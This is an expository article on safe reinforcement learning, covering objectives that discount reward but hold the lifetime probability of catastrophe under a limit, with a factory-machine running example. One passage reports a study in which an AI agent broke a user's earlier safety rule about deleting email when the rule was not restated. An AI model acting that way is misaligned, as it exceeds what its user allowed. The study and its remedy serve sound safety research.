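# Discounted rewards and undiscounted safety constraints in one agent objective

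## Background: reward, cost and the weight given to the future

An agent that acts over time needs an objective, a rule that ranks its possible courses of action by their outcomes. In one family of objectives, the agent maximises a reward that counts for less the later it arrives. It must also keep the chance of ever causing a catastrophe below a fixed limit, and a late catastrophe counts as much as an early one. Such objectives appear in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

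*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the example of a chemical plant. The controller's reward is the plant's yield, but too much heat or pressure may blow the plant up. With human lives at stake, it seems wrong to treat an explosion as just another reduction in yield. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore separate yield from risk, maximising yield while holding the probability of disaster under a threshold that the user sets.

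### Steps, states and policies

The standard model of an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward r_t. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

In a simple example, a factory machine is either running or wrecked. While it runs, its controller can work it safely, which earns 1 per step and never damages it, or fast, which earns 2 per step but wrecks it with probability 0.01 at each step. A wrecked machine earns nothing and stays wrecked. The wreck is a catastrophe, which here means an event that can happen only once and cannot be undone, modelled as a state the process never leaves. The hazard of fast work, which is the probability of catastrophe at a given step if none has happened before, is 0.01.

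A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, sorts policies by the information they use:

- A stationary policy depends on the present state alone ("always work fast").
- A date-dependent policy, which Carmon calls a Markov policy, also uses the step number ("fast for the first five steps, then safely").
- A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened ("fast until the bearings have overheated twice").

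Any of these policies may also choose between actions at random. Engineers seldom consider policies that aren't stationary, and ordinary problems don't require them. Carmon notes that with one reward and one constant discount factor, there is always an optimal stationary policy that doesn't randomize. With a second discount factor, such a policy is no longer guaranteed to exist.

### Three ways of adding up

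A policy produces an endless stream of rewards, and the designer has to turn the stream into one number. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, compare the main candidates. The simplest is the expected total:

E[r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + …]

Without discounting, every reward has the same weight whenever it comes, and the sum may be infinite. A machine that works safely forever earns an infinite total, and so does one that works fast for a week, survives, and then works safely forever, which means the total cannot rank them.

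The discounted sum multiplies each reward by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …] = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

With γ = 0.9, working safely forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Working fast forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 18.3, even though the machine is certain to be wrecked eventually. Raising γ to 0.999 gives later steps more weight, and this alone reverses the order: safe work is then worth 1,000 and fast work about 182. The two are worth the same when γ is just above 0.99.

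The sum of all the weights, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The steps within the horizon carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, and the rest falls on later steps and fades quickly. Dewanto and Gallagher show that an agent that ignores everything from step τ onwards loses at most γ^τ r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. For the machine at γ = 0.9, all rewards after the hundredth step are together worth less than 0.0006.

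Under the average criterion the designer takes reward per step in the long run:

lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)]

Measured by long-run average reward, safe work scores 1. Fast work scores 0, because the machine is certain to be wrecked eventually and earns nothing afterwards. Five fast steps followed by safe work score 0.99⁵, about 0.951, which is the chance that the machine survives those five steps. The extra money earned in those steps doesn't affect the score, because rewards over any finite period don't change the long-run average. For the same reason, if every policy ends in a state without reward, all policies have the same average.

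That insensitivity is useful in safety work. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 otherwise, and any violation is permanent, then its long-run average reward equals the probability of staying safe forever. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) builds its method on this identity. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) recasts a related task, reaching a target while avoiding danger, as an average-reward problem with a constraint.

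### The central problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the cost c_t, which records harm or the breach of a rule and stays apart from the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the most popular version with a discount factor for each, γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost:

maximise E[Σ γ_r^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_c^t c_t] ≤ d

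where d is the limit. To put a catastrophe into this form, charge a cost of 1 when it happens and 0 at all other times. The undiscounted sum of costs is then 1 if the catastrophe ever occurs and 0 if it never does, and the expected value of such a number is simply the probability of the event. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this and point out that it needs a cost discount factor of exactly 1. The central problem follows:

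maximise E[Σ γ_r^t r_t] subject to P(catastrophe ever) ≤ ε, with γ_r < 1

The problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a reward discount factor γ_r below 1 and a cost discount factor γ_c equal to 1. The risk allowance ε is the largest permitted probability of catastrophe over the whole future. With ε = 0.05, the machine may work fast for five steps in its lifetime, at a risk of about 4.9%. A sixth fast step would raise the risk to 5.9% and exceed the limit. When the controller should use those five steps depends on the difference between the two discount factors.

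Most of the literature does not set γ_c to 1. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, note that cost and reward can have different discount factors, but use the same one for both "for notational simplicity". *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a CMDP with a single γ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use two factors, both below 1. Limits on probability can also involve discounting. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the designer caps the probability that a discounted sum of costs exceeds a budget.

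Discounting the cost can change whether a policy counts as safe. If the machine always works fast, with a 1% chance of being wrecked at each step, and its cost is discounted at 0.9, the discounted risk is 0.01/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2%. The policy would meet a 10% limit on discounted risk even though it is certain to wreck the machine eventually.

A designer can combine reward and cost by setting a hard limit on cost, so that the agent chooses the most rewarding policy within that limit. With a penalty, the designer instead subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and lets the agent trade one against the other. Under strict priority, the agent compares policies by safety first and uses reward only to break ties, so the machine never works fast.

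A well-chosen penalty on cost can often replace a limit on it. The usual method, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* restates, seeks the policy that maximises reward minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit, and raises λ while cost exceeds the limit; λ is then the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. A penalty weight set in advance gives little assurance that the limit will be met. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that penalties rarely provide guarantees, and Tangri and Calliess add that tuning them may be too demanding. Wachi and colleagues show that when reward and cost have the same discount factor (γ_r = γ_c), the penalty can be merged with the reward at every step, which leaves an ordinary MDP with one reward signal. This merging fails when the factors differ, as they do when rewards are discounted and safety constraints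 are not.

### Why designers discount reward

Some reasons for discounting are facts about the world. Money received now can earn interest, and a discount factor γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, about 5.3% at γ = 0.95. The work may also stop for reasons outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure or an owner switching the machine off. If that happens with probability 1 − γ at every step, the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward up to the stop.

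Other reasons for discounting are computational, and Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor chosen for such reasons artificial. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. It also makes the standard algorithms converge, because each round of updates multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates by at most γ, so repeated rounds approach the same answer from any starting point. Lowering γ shortens the horizon, which reduces noise in the estimates but adds some bias. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows for several learning methods that lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting, which helps when data are scarce. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practitioners using neural networks generally get steadier performance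 from a γ below 1 even when the true objective is undiscounted.

Researchers disagree about how far convenience justifies discounting. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the historical motive was practical and that nobody had established that a fixed discount suits general use, such as modelling human preferences. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, go further and argue that, for tasks without an end, discounting is incompatible with the approximations that large problems require, and that designers should maximise average reward instead. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) allows γ = 1 for finite tasks and treats the discount factor as part of the objective.

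The reason for choosing a particular γ_r matters for safety. If an engineer chose 0.99 because training became unstable at 0.999, that value doesn't reflect how much anyone minds a disaster at step 2,000. Copying it into γ_c would discount future harm for a reason unrelated to how bad that harm is.

### Whether harm should carry the same discount

There is a good case for discounting harm that is purely financial. An owner who must replace a machine in fourteen years can cover the cost by setting aside about half of it today at 5% interest. This reasoning does not carry over directly to lives. In *Discounting the future*, Broome (1994) argues that one can consistently discount marketed commodities and refuse to discount well-being. He thinks much of the disagreement over discounting arises because the two sides have different goods in mind.

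The refusal to discount future welfare has a long history in economics. Frank Ramsey called the discounting of "future enjoyments" ethically indefensible (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018). Economists commonly split the discount rate into two parts using the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg. The ηg part accounts for growth, since an extra unit of consumption will do people less good if they are richer. The δ part is pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight just because it comes later. Greaves surveys the arguments for and against it. Critics object that, because discounting compounds, even a fairly low rate gives the events of future centuries vanishingly little weight (*Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change*). At 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today.

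Chichilnisky and colleagues also report the best-known obstacle to equal weights, Tjalling Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of endless streams of welfare can treat all dates equally. Kenneth Arrow accepted the argument, perhaps reluctantly. The obstacle does not apply to the constraint in the central problem, because a catastrophe that can happen only once adds at most 1 to the sum of costs. The undiscounted sum is therefore always finite, and any two policies can be compared on it. An agent can give late catastrophes full weight without solving the general problem of infinite welfare.

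A better argument for discounting harm assumes that the machine stops running at a random time. Suppose the owner scraps the machine with probability 1 − γ_r at each step, and a scrapped machine is harmless. Then the risk discounted at γ_r is the true probability that a wreck happens before the machine is scrapped, so reward and harm should have the same discount factor. The argument fails when the danger continues after the income ends, as with buried waste or an abandoned dam.

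The dispute over γ_c matters only if the designer allows some risk. *SB-TRPO* (2025) holds that no amount of catastrophic failure can meaningfully be called "acceptable" in truly safety-critical uses, and sets the limit at zero. Costs are never negative, so a discounted sum with an expected value of zero leaves no room for harm at any date, and every γ_c above zero gives the same constraint.

The opposing view is that an agent should have only one discount factor, because with more than one its plans can become inconsistent over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, values work at 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9, and adds the two discounted values. Working for ever is worth 3.00, and playing today before working for ever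 is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the same calculation gives the same result, and the agent postpones work again. It ends up playing for ever, which is worth 1.00, the least of the three plans. Time inconsistency means preferring one plan for a future time and then a different plan when that time arrives, without any new information.

Pitis generalises the example into a theorem. It assumes that each objective and their combination obey the usual axioms of expected utility, that preferences today about tomorrow's choices match the preferences held tomorrow, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no combined preference can meet all these conditions unless it depends on the past. The conflict does not arise when the discount factors are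 equal.

The theorem concerns weighted sums, so it applies to weighted penalties. Hard limits have a different problem, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates with a small example. The same problem arises with the machine. Under a 5% risk limit, a plan with four fast steps (3.9% risk) is preferred to a plan with eight (7.7%), because the second breaks the limit. If a coin flip instead decides between each plan and never working fast, both gambles fall under 5%, and the one with eight fast steps is preferred because it earns more. Mixing the same alternative into both plans has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Equal discount factors would not fix this, because the limit itself causes the reversal.

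Neither result shows that late harm deserves less weight. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Mixed Criteria* that the parts of a real problem often change at unrelated rates, so a single discount factor would misdescribe it. For example, interest may run at one rate while the price of computing power falls at another. Pitis's remedy is state augmentation rather than forcing the factors to agree. State augmentation adds a remembered quantity to the state, here one number per objective, so that the agent's choices can depend on what it has already done.

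## What a limit on the chance of ever failing demands

The factory machine can always switch to safe work, which carries no risk, so its 5% limit is easy to meet. Suppose instead that even careful running wrecks the machine with probability 0.001 at each step. If the controller never stops the machine, the chance that it is eventually wrecked is 100%, which exceeds a limit of 5% or even 99%.

### From hazards to survival

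Write h_t for the hazard at step t. To last n steps, the machine must survive step 0, then survive step 1 given that it survived step 0, and so on. These conditional probabilities multiply:

P(no catastrophe in the first n steps) = (1 − h_0)(1 − h_1) … (1 − h_(n−1))

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies this product to anything that can end only once, from a species to the data on a hard drive. With a constant hazard h, the product is (1 − h)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At h = 0.001, the risk of a wreck is about 1% after 10 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A 5% limit on that risk allows 51 steps.

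The machine has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazards fall toward zero fast enough. When each h_t is below 1, the infinite product is positive if and only if the sum h_0 + h_1 + h_2 + … is finite.

The proof starts from the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so the chance of surviving n steps is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards. If the sum grows without limit, that chance goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step N onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after N can't exceed their sum, so a machine that reaches step N survives from there with probability at least one half. It also has a positive chance of reaching N, because only finitely many steps come before it.

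Hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall towards zero, but too slowly to leave a positive chance of surviving them all. The chance of surviving the first n is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives survival of the whole sequence an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving them all is one half. Medical statistics has the same condition in continuous time. According to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), if the total hazard stays finite, some individuals never suffer the event, and their share is sometimes called the cure fraction.

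The limit ε requires the sum of the hazards over all steps to be small as well as finite. A hazard that starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 2% per step adds up to 0.05, which gives a lifetime risk of 4.9% and just meets a 5% limit. If it shrinks by only 1% per step, the lifetime risk is 9.5%.

In practice the hazard depends on what has happened so far. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version of the result that doesn't assume independent steps. If the hazard at step k is at least b_k after any history without a failure, and the b_k have an infinite sum, then eventual failure is certain. They add that a hazard that is merely positive at every step doesn't guarantee failure.

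### Other measures of the same risk

The table gives several measures of one policy, which runs the machine forever at a hazard of 0.001.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a wreck, ever | 1 |
| Discounted risk, γ_c = 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Discounted risk, γ_c = 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Discounted risk, γ_c = 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| Long-run average cost, if the wreck costs 1 once | 0 |
| Long-run average cost, if the wreck costs 1 at every later step | 1 |

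To get the discounted values, let τ be the step at which the catastrophe happens, counting from 0. A cost of 1 at step τ has a discounted weight of γ^τ, and its expected value is

E[γ^τ] = Σ γ^t (1 − h)^t h = h/(1 − γ(1 − h))

For a small hazard h, the discounted risk is close to h/(h + 1 − γ), so it depends on the ratio of h to 1 − γ. When the two are equal, the risk is about one half, whatever their size.

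A discounted risk of 0.09 is the correct probability of failure for a machine that its owner scraps with probability 0.01 after each step, but it is a large underestimate for a machine that keeps running. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves the equivalent result for a controller that tries to reach a target. Often nobody expects the machine to stop at random. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, offers the random stop as an interpretation of a discount factor introduced to make the calculation converge.

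Raising γ_c helps, since the discounted chance of reaching a state approaches the true chance as the discount factor approaches 1, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves. But how close to 1 it must be depends on the hazard. At γ_c = 0.999, a constant hazard of 0.00001 gives a discounted risk of about 1%, while the true risk is 100%. To bring the discounted figure up to 90%, the designer must set 1 − γ_c to about a ninth of the hazard, which requires knowing roughly how small the hazard is. Only a limit of zero avoids this problem, because a policy with no discounted risk also has no true risk.

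Average cost has a different weakness, because a one-off cost for wrecking the machine adds nothing to a long-run average. Every policy therefore scores zero, even one that wrecks the machine immediately. The average equals the chance of ever wrecking the machine only if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step the machine spends wrecked.

### Counting failures

A catastrophe happens at most once, so the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of one. Lesser failures can recur, so their expected number can exceed the probability of at least one. If a vehicle breaks a speed limit with probability 0.001 at each step, independently, it averages one breach per 1,000 steps. But about 37% of runs of that length contain no breach, so the probability of at least one is about 63%.

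By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Here that sum is the expected number of breaches, so keeping it below ε also keeps the probability of any breach below ε.

The method is safe, but it can be too strict. When breaches are rare and independent, the sum is only slightly higher than the true probability of a breach. Over 50 steps at 0.001 each, the sum is 0.05 and the true probability is 0.049. The gap is much larger when breaches come in clusters. If one run in a hundred produces ten breaches and the rest produce none, the sum, which equals the expected number of breaches, is 0.1, although the probability of any breach is only 0.01. A designer who caps the sum at 0.05 would reject this policy, even though it uses only a fifth of the permitted risk.

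*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) recounts how control engineers have long used Boole's inequality to split a limit ε on the chance of failing over N steps into N separate limits, one for each step. As N grows without bound, equal shares of ε/N shrink to zero. Unequal shares of ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on add up to ε, but they commit half the allowance to the first step whether or not the controller needs it there.

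Cordiano and his co-authors study the central problem itself, with a discounted running cost and an undiscounted limit on ever leaving a safe region. They avoid Boole's inequality by counting only the first violation, which their controller tracks by adding remembered quantities to the state. A run can have only one first violation, so the probabilities add up exactly:

Σ P(first violation at step t) = P(violation ever)

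After the first violation, the constraint no longer matters, and the optimal controller optimizes only performance. In the simulation, a vehicle may hit an obstacle with probability at most 0.1. Once it has done so, a second collision does not count against that limit. This is acceptable if the first failure is a true catastrophe that leaves nothing to protect, but if failures can recur, the designer needs a further limit.

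### When the limit can be met

According to Cordiano and colleagues, meeting the limit requires a policy that makes the probability of a first violation at step t fall to zero "fast enough". These probabilities must add up to at most ε over all steps, so falling to zero is not sufficient. Under a constant hazard of 0.001, for example, the probability that the first violation happens at step t is 0.001 × 0.999^t, which falls exponentially, but the sum over all steps is 1.

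One might think that this is possible only if random disturbances have a maximum size, since otherwise a large enough shock could always push the system out of its safe region. Cordiano and colleagues give a counterexample. In their system, the expected squared distance from a target shrinks over time:

E[‖x_t‖²] ≤ c ρ^t ‖x_0‖², with ρ < 1

Suppose that every state outside the safe region has a squared distance of at least a. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a with probability at most m/a. The chance of being outside at step t is therefore at most cρ^t‖x_0‖²/a, and over all steps the risk is at most

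c‖x_0‖²/(a(1 − ρ))

With c = 1, a = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the nearest danger 1 away from the target, a 5% limit is sure to hold if the system starts within about 0.07 of the target. Individual shocks can be any size, but their typical size has to shrink as the system nears its target or as time passes.

If unbounded shocks keep the same typical size forever, the hazard generally doesn't fall to zero. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) handles such systems by limiting a discounted sum of violation probabilities. For a constant violation probability p, this sum is p/(1 − γ), which is finite, so the controller may be able to satisfy the constraint. This constraint is weaker, since it gives earlier violations more weight than later ones and doesn't cap the chance of ever having one.

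When a system's dynamics and disturbances stay the same over time, whether it can have a positive chance of staying safe forever depends on which sets of states the safe region contains. Suppose the region is compact, which in ordinary space means that it includes its boundary and has finite extent. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) cites a theorem that the chance of staying in such a region forever is zero from every starting point if and only if the region contains no absorbing set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a sharper version for disturbances confined to a known range in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They show that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the region contains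 a set that no allowed sequence of disturbances can push the system out of.

Lasting safety thus needs somewhere that failure is impossible, not just unlikely. The counterexample fits this when shocks scale with distance from the target, because a system exactly at the target stays there. Wu and his co-authors use their theorem to certify a system in two steps. They first find a set that the system can't leave, then use samples to estimate the chance of reaching it safely within a finite time.

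For the machine with a hazard of 0.001, the only such place may be the off state. If a stopped machine can't explode, a controller can meet the 5% limit by running the machine for up to 51 steps and then switching it off for good. If a stopped machine can still explode at the same rate, no policy meets the limit.

### Whether any real system qualifies

An engineered system can, in principle, have hazards with a finite sum if it keeps gaining backups. Eubanks examines a favourable case, in which data are copied onto hard drives that each fail with probability q in a year. The owner adds one drive every year and rebuilds any that fail. The data are lost in year n only if all n drives fail that year, which has probability q^n. These hazards have a finite sum, and even with q = 0.5 the data last forever with probability 0.289. But this result depends on the drives failing independently. Any constant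 yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy, such as a comet strike, reduces the probability of lasting forever to zero.

Measurements of AI agents give little reason to expect a finite sum either, although they concern failed tasks and broken instructions, which are much milder than catastrophes. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews later analyses that fit the success rate with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. On such a curve the hazard keeps falling, but the total hazard (t/s)^κ still grows without limit, so the chance of failure approaches 1 as tasks get longer. Zhao also shows that these fits can't establish that the hazard falls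 within a task, because a mixture of hard and easy tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve.

Shen and colleagues tested whether agents keep to a safety rule, such as asking before deleting email, when the user stated it many turns earlier. In 11.5% of matched pairs of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the rule when the user restated it and broke it when the user didn't. If an agent that had kept the rule so far had an 11.5% chance of breaking it on each such occasion, it would more likely than not have broken it by the sixth. But the 11.5% is an average over test cases, and the theorem needs a lower bound that holds on every occasion.

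Their remedy restores forgotten rules and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With it, they recorded no such breaches by GPT-5.5 in 515 pairs. The check is meant to reduce the hazard to zero for the violations it covers, though they concede that some risk remains if other parts of the system fail. The size of that risk can't be determined from this test. Even if the pairs were independent, a true breach rate of 0.5% would produce no breaches in 515 pairs about one time in thirteen. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach would stay within a 5% limit for only ten occasions.

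A practical reply to the objection is that nobody needs a machine to last forever. Wu and colleagues themselves accept that safety over a finite time is often enough for tasks with a definite mission. Over N steps, a constant hazard meets the limit if it is no more than about ε/N per step. A machine that takes one step a minute for 30 years takes about 16 million steps, so a 5% limit allows a hazard of roughly three in a billion per step. That is demanding but possible in principle. Rare outside events also no longer dominate the calculation. An event with a yearly chance of one in a million adds only 0.003 percentage points to the chance of failure over the 30 years.

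Another response is to penalize the agent only for the risk it adds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* does this for side effects by comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing. But doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

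Where failures vary in size, the designer can limit their severity instead. Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021), in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, give the example of storm drains, which may be bound to overflow in heavy rain. If every policy eventually leads to an overflow, policies can't be ranked by the probability of overflow, so their method compares the size of the largest overflow, averaged over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

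A long finite horizon is reasonable for most machines, provided it covers the whole period of danger. A horizon of N steps gives full weight to harm before step N and none to harm afterwards. If a dam's controller has a 30-year horizon, the constraint gives it no reason to prevent a collapse in year 31.

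## How unequal discounting moves reward and risk in time

Once a system can meet its risk limit, its controller must choose when to take the permitted risk. Suppose the factory machine can again work safely for a reward of 1 per step or fast for a reward of 2, but each fast step now has a hazard of 0.001. The reward discount factor is 0.99 and the risk allowance is 1%. Ten fast steps carry a total risk of just under 1%, and an eleventh would exceed the limit. The controller may take those ten steps at any time.

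### The changing price of risk

The Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on risk, so that reward and risk can go into one sum. If a fast step brings extra reward g and hazard h, then taking it at step t changes the objective by

γ_r^t g − λ γ_c^t h

Strictly, both terms also carry the probability that the machine is still running at step t, but this doesn't affect the sign. The formula ignores the fact that a machine wrecked now can't fail again later, which would lower the price of risk by about 1% at most in this example. Dividing by γ_r^t gives

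g − λ (γ_c/γ_r)^t h

The extra reward is now constant, and the price of risk changes by a factor of γ_c/γ_r at each step. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 1, the price rises by about 1% per step and doubles every 69 steps. The expression changes sign at

t* = ln(g/(λh)) / ln(γ_c/γ_r)

If γ_c is larger than γ_r, fast work is worth the risk only before the switching date t*. If γ_c is smaller, fast work is worth the risk only after t*. If the two are equal, the weight of risk relative to reward stays constant, so there is no switching date.

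Pitis derives the same ratio from his axioms. To combine two objectives consistently, an agent has to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. In his example of work and play, the weights start equal, and after one day they are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play.

Cordiano and colleagues call the gap between their discounted running cost and undiscounted limit a "temporal mismatch", and warn that it can make the best policy vary with time. Their controller therefore includes γ^t in its state, so its actions can depend on how much performance still matters relative to the fixed weight on a violation. In their simulation γ is 0.95, so the relative weight of safety doubles about every 14 steps.

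### Early risk

In the machine example, a wreck also ends the machine's income, so g must include that loss. A safe future is worth 100, or 99 when discounted back one step. A fast step earns 1 extra but has a 0.001 chance of losing that 99, so g is 1 − 0.099 = 0.901. The table compares five plans.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 100 | 0 |
| Ten fast steps at once, then safe | 108.6 | 1% |
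| Ten fast steps from step 100, otherwise safe | 103.1 | 1% |
| Ten fast steps from step 500, otherwise safe | 100.06 | 1% |
| Always fast | 182 | 100% |

The best of these plans that meets the limit takes all ten fast steps at the start. Postponing them to step 500 loses almost all of the gain without making the machine any safer over its lifetime. A multiplier of about 820 produces this plan, because t* is then 9.4 and the controller works fast from step 0 to step 9. The ten steps leave a little of the allowance unused, enough to work fast at the eleventh step with a probability of about 4.5%.

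Discounting determines when the controller takes its fast steps, but not how many it can take, which depends on the hazard and the allowance. Reward discount factors of 0.9 and 0.998 would also put all ten fast steps at the start, although postponing them would reduce the discounted reward much less at 0.998.

When opportunities differ, it can be better to save some risk for later. With no discount on risk, the controller should rank the possible fast steps by γ_r^t g/h, the discounted gain per unit of hazard, and choose the highest-ranked steps until the risk allowance runs out. Suppose a rush order at step 50 raises the pay for fast work from 2 to 3. Taking it is worth 1.15 after discounting, compared with 0.82 for the tenth early step, so the controller should save one fast step for it. At step 100, the same order would be worth only 0.70, so the controller should take the tenth early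 step instead.

Improving technology can also reverse the order. If the hazard of fast work falls by more than about 1% per step, the controller should wait, because each unit of risk will yield more discounted reward later. Timing emissions under a carbon budget is a similar problem.

After the ten steps, the controller has to account for having used its 1% allowance. If the allowance reset at every step, the controller would never slow down.

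### Deferred risk

The opposite happens when the designer discounts risk more than reward. Suppose γ_c is 0.99, γ_r is 0.995, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. The weight on risk relative to reward then falls by about 0.5% per step.

If the machine works fast from the start and never stops, its discounted risk is about 0.091, nine times the limit. Each safe step beforehand multiplies that figure by 0.99. After 220 safe steps it is just below 0.01, so the controller may then work fast forever. This plan is worth about 244, compared with 200 for always working safely. Working fast for only the first ten steps would use about the same discounted allowance but be worth only 208. Its true risk would be 1%, whereas the plan with 220 safe steps is certain to wreck the machine eventually.

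If an agent uses none of its discounted risk limit, the limit grows when measured from each later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.01 becomes 0.01/0.99 after one safe step. After 220 safe steps it reaches 0.0913, just enough to allow fast work at every step from then on.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* studies a controller that minimises an undiscounted performance cost under a discounted limit on violations. It proves that if the designer builds the controller around the feedback rule that would be best without the limit, the controller's behaviour converges to that rule over time. The paper describes this as expected, since the constraint ignores long-run behaviour. The limit may still matter at the start. In the paper's numerical example, the discounted sum of violation probabilities may not exceed 3.5, but the upper bound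 on that sum for the rule designed without the limit is 4.7. The bound is loose, so the rule might comply, but the method couldn't certify that it does.

With equal discount factors, the controller no longer has this reason to prefer one date over another. If both factors are 0.99, each 0.01 of discounted risk yields about 9 of discounted reward, whether the controller takes the risk immediately or after 220 steps. The controller is then indifferent between a plan with a true lifetime risk of about 1% and one that ends in certain catastrophe. Equal factors therefore don't protect against deferred risk, although they give no reason to choose it.

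### Deferred spending on safety

An agent can also postpone safety measures when they cost money. Suppose a health programme costs $1 million and saves ten lives in whichever year it runs. At 5% interest, running it next year costs about $952,000 in today's money. If the ten lives count the same in either year, waiting is better. The same is true every year, so the programme never starts.

*Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* shows that if planners discount costs but not benefits, delaying a programme always improves it, provided the ability to save lives doesn't decline too quickly. Health economists call this the Keeler–Cretin paradox, and the paper uses it to defend equal discount rates for costs and lives. According to the overview *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, some economists reply that the paradox has limited practical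 significance.

A lifetime risk limit ends the delay if waiting is dangerous. Suppose the machine runs only at the safe speed but has a fault with a hazard of 0.0001 per step, and a repair that reduces reward by 20 removes the fault for good. Repairing at once leaves a total value of 80. Under a 1% limit, the controller can wait 100 steps, which shrinks the discounted loss from the repair to about 7 and raises the total value to 92. It must then make the repair, because further delay would exceed the limit.

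If the machine could also work fast, late repair and fast work would compete for the same risk allowance. At the start, delaying the repair saves about twice as much per unit of risk as working fast earns. An agent that never works fast looks cautious, but it may be using its allowance to delay maintenance.

Without a lifetime limit, the agent may never accept the immediate cost of leaving danger. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, derive conditions under which discounting stops an agent from reaching its goal, and recommend optimising the true cost instead. Suppose leaving a danger zone costs 12 at once, and staying costs 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost of staying forever is only 9, so the agent stays. Without discounting, the cost of staying exceeds 12 after 13 steps.

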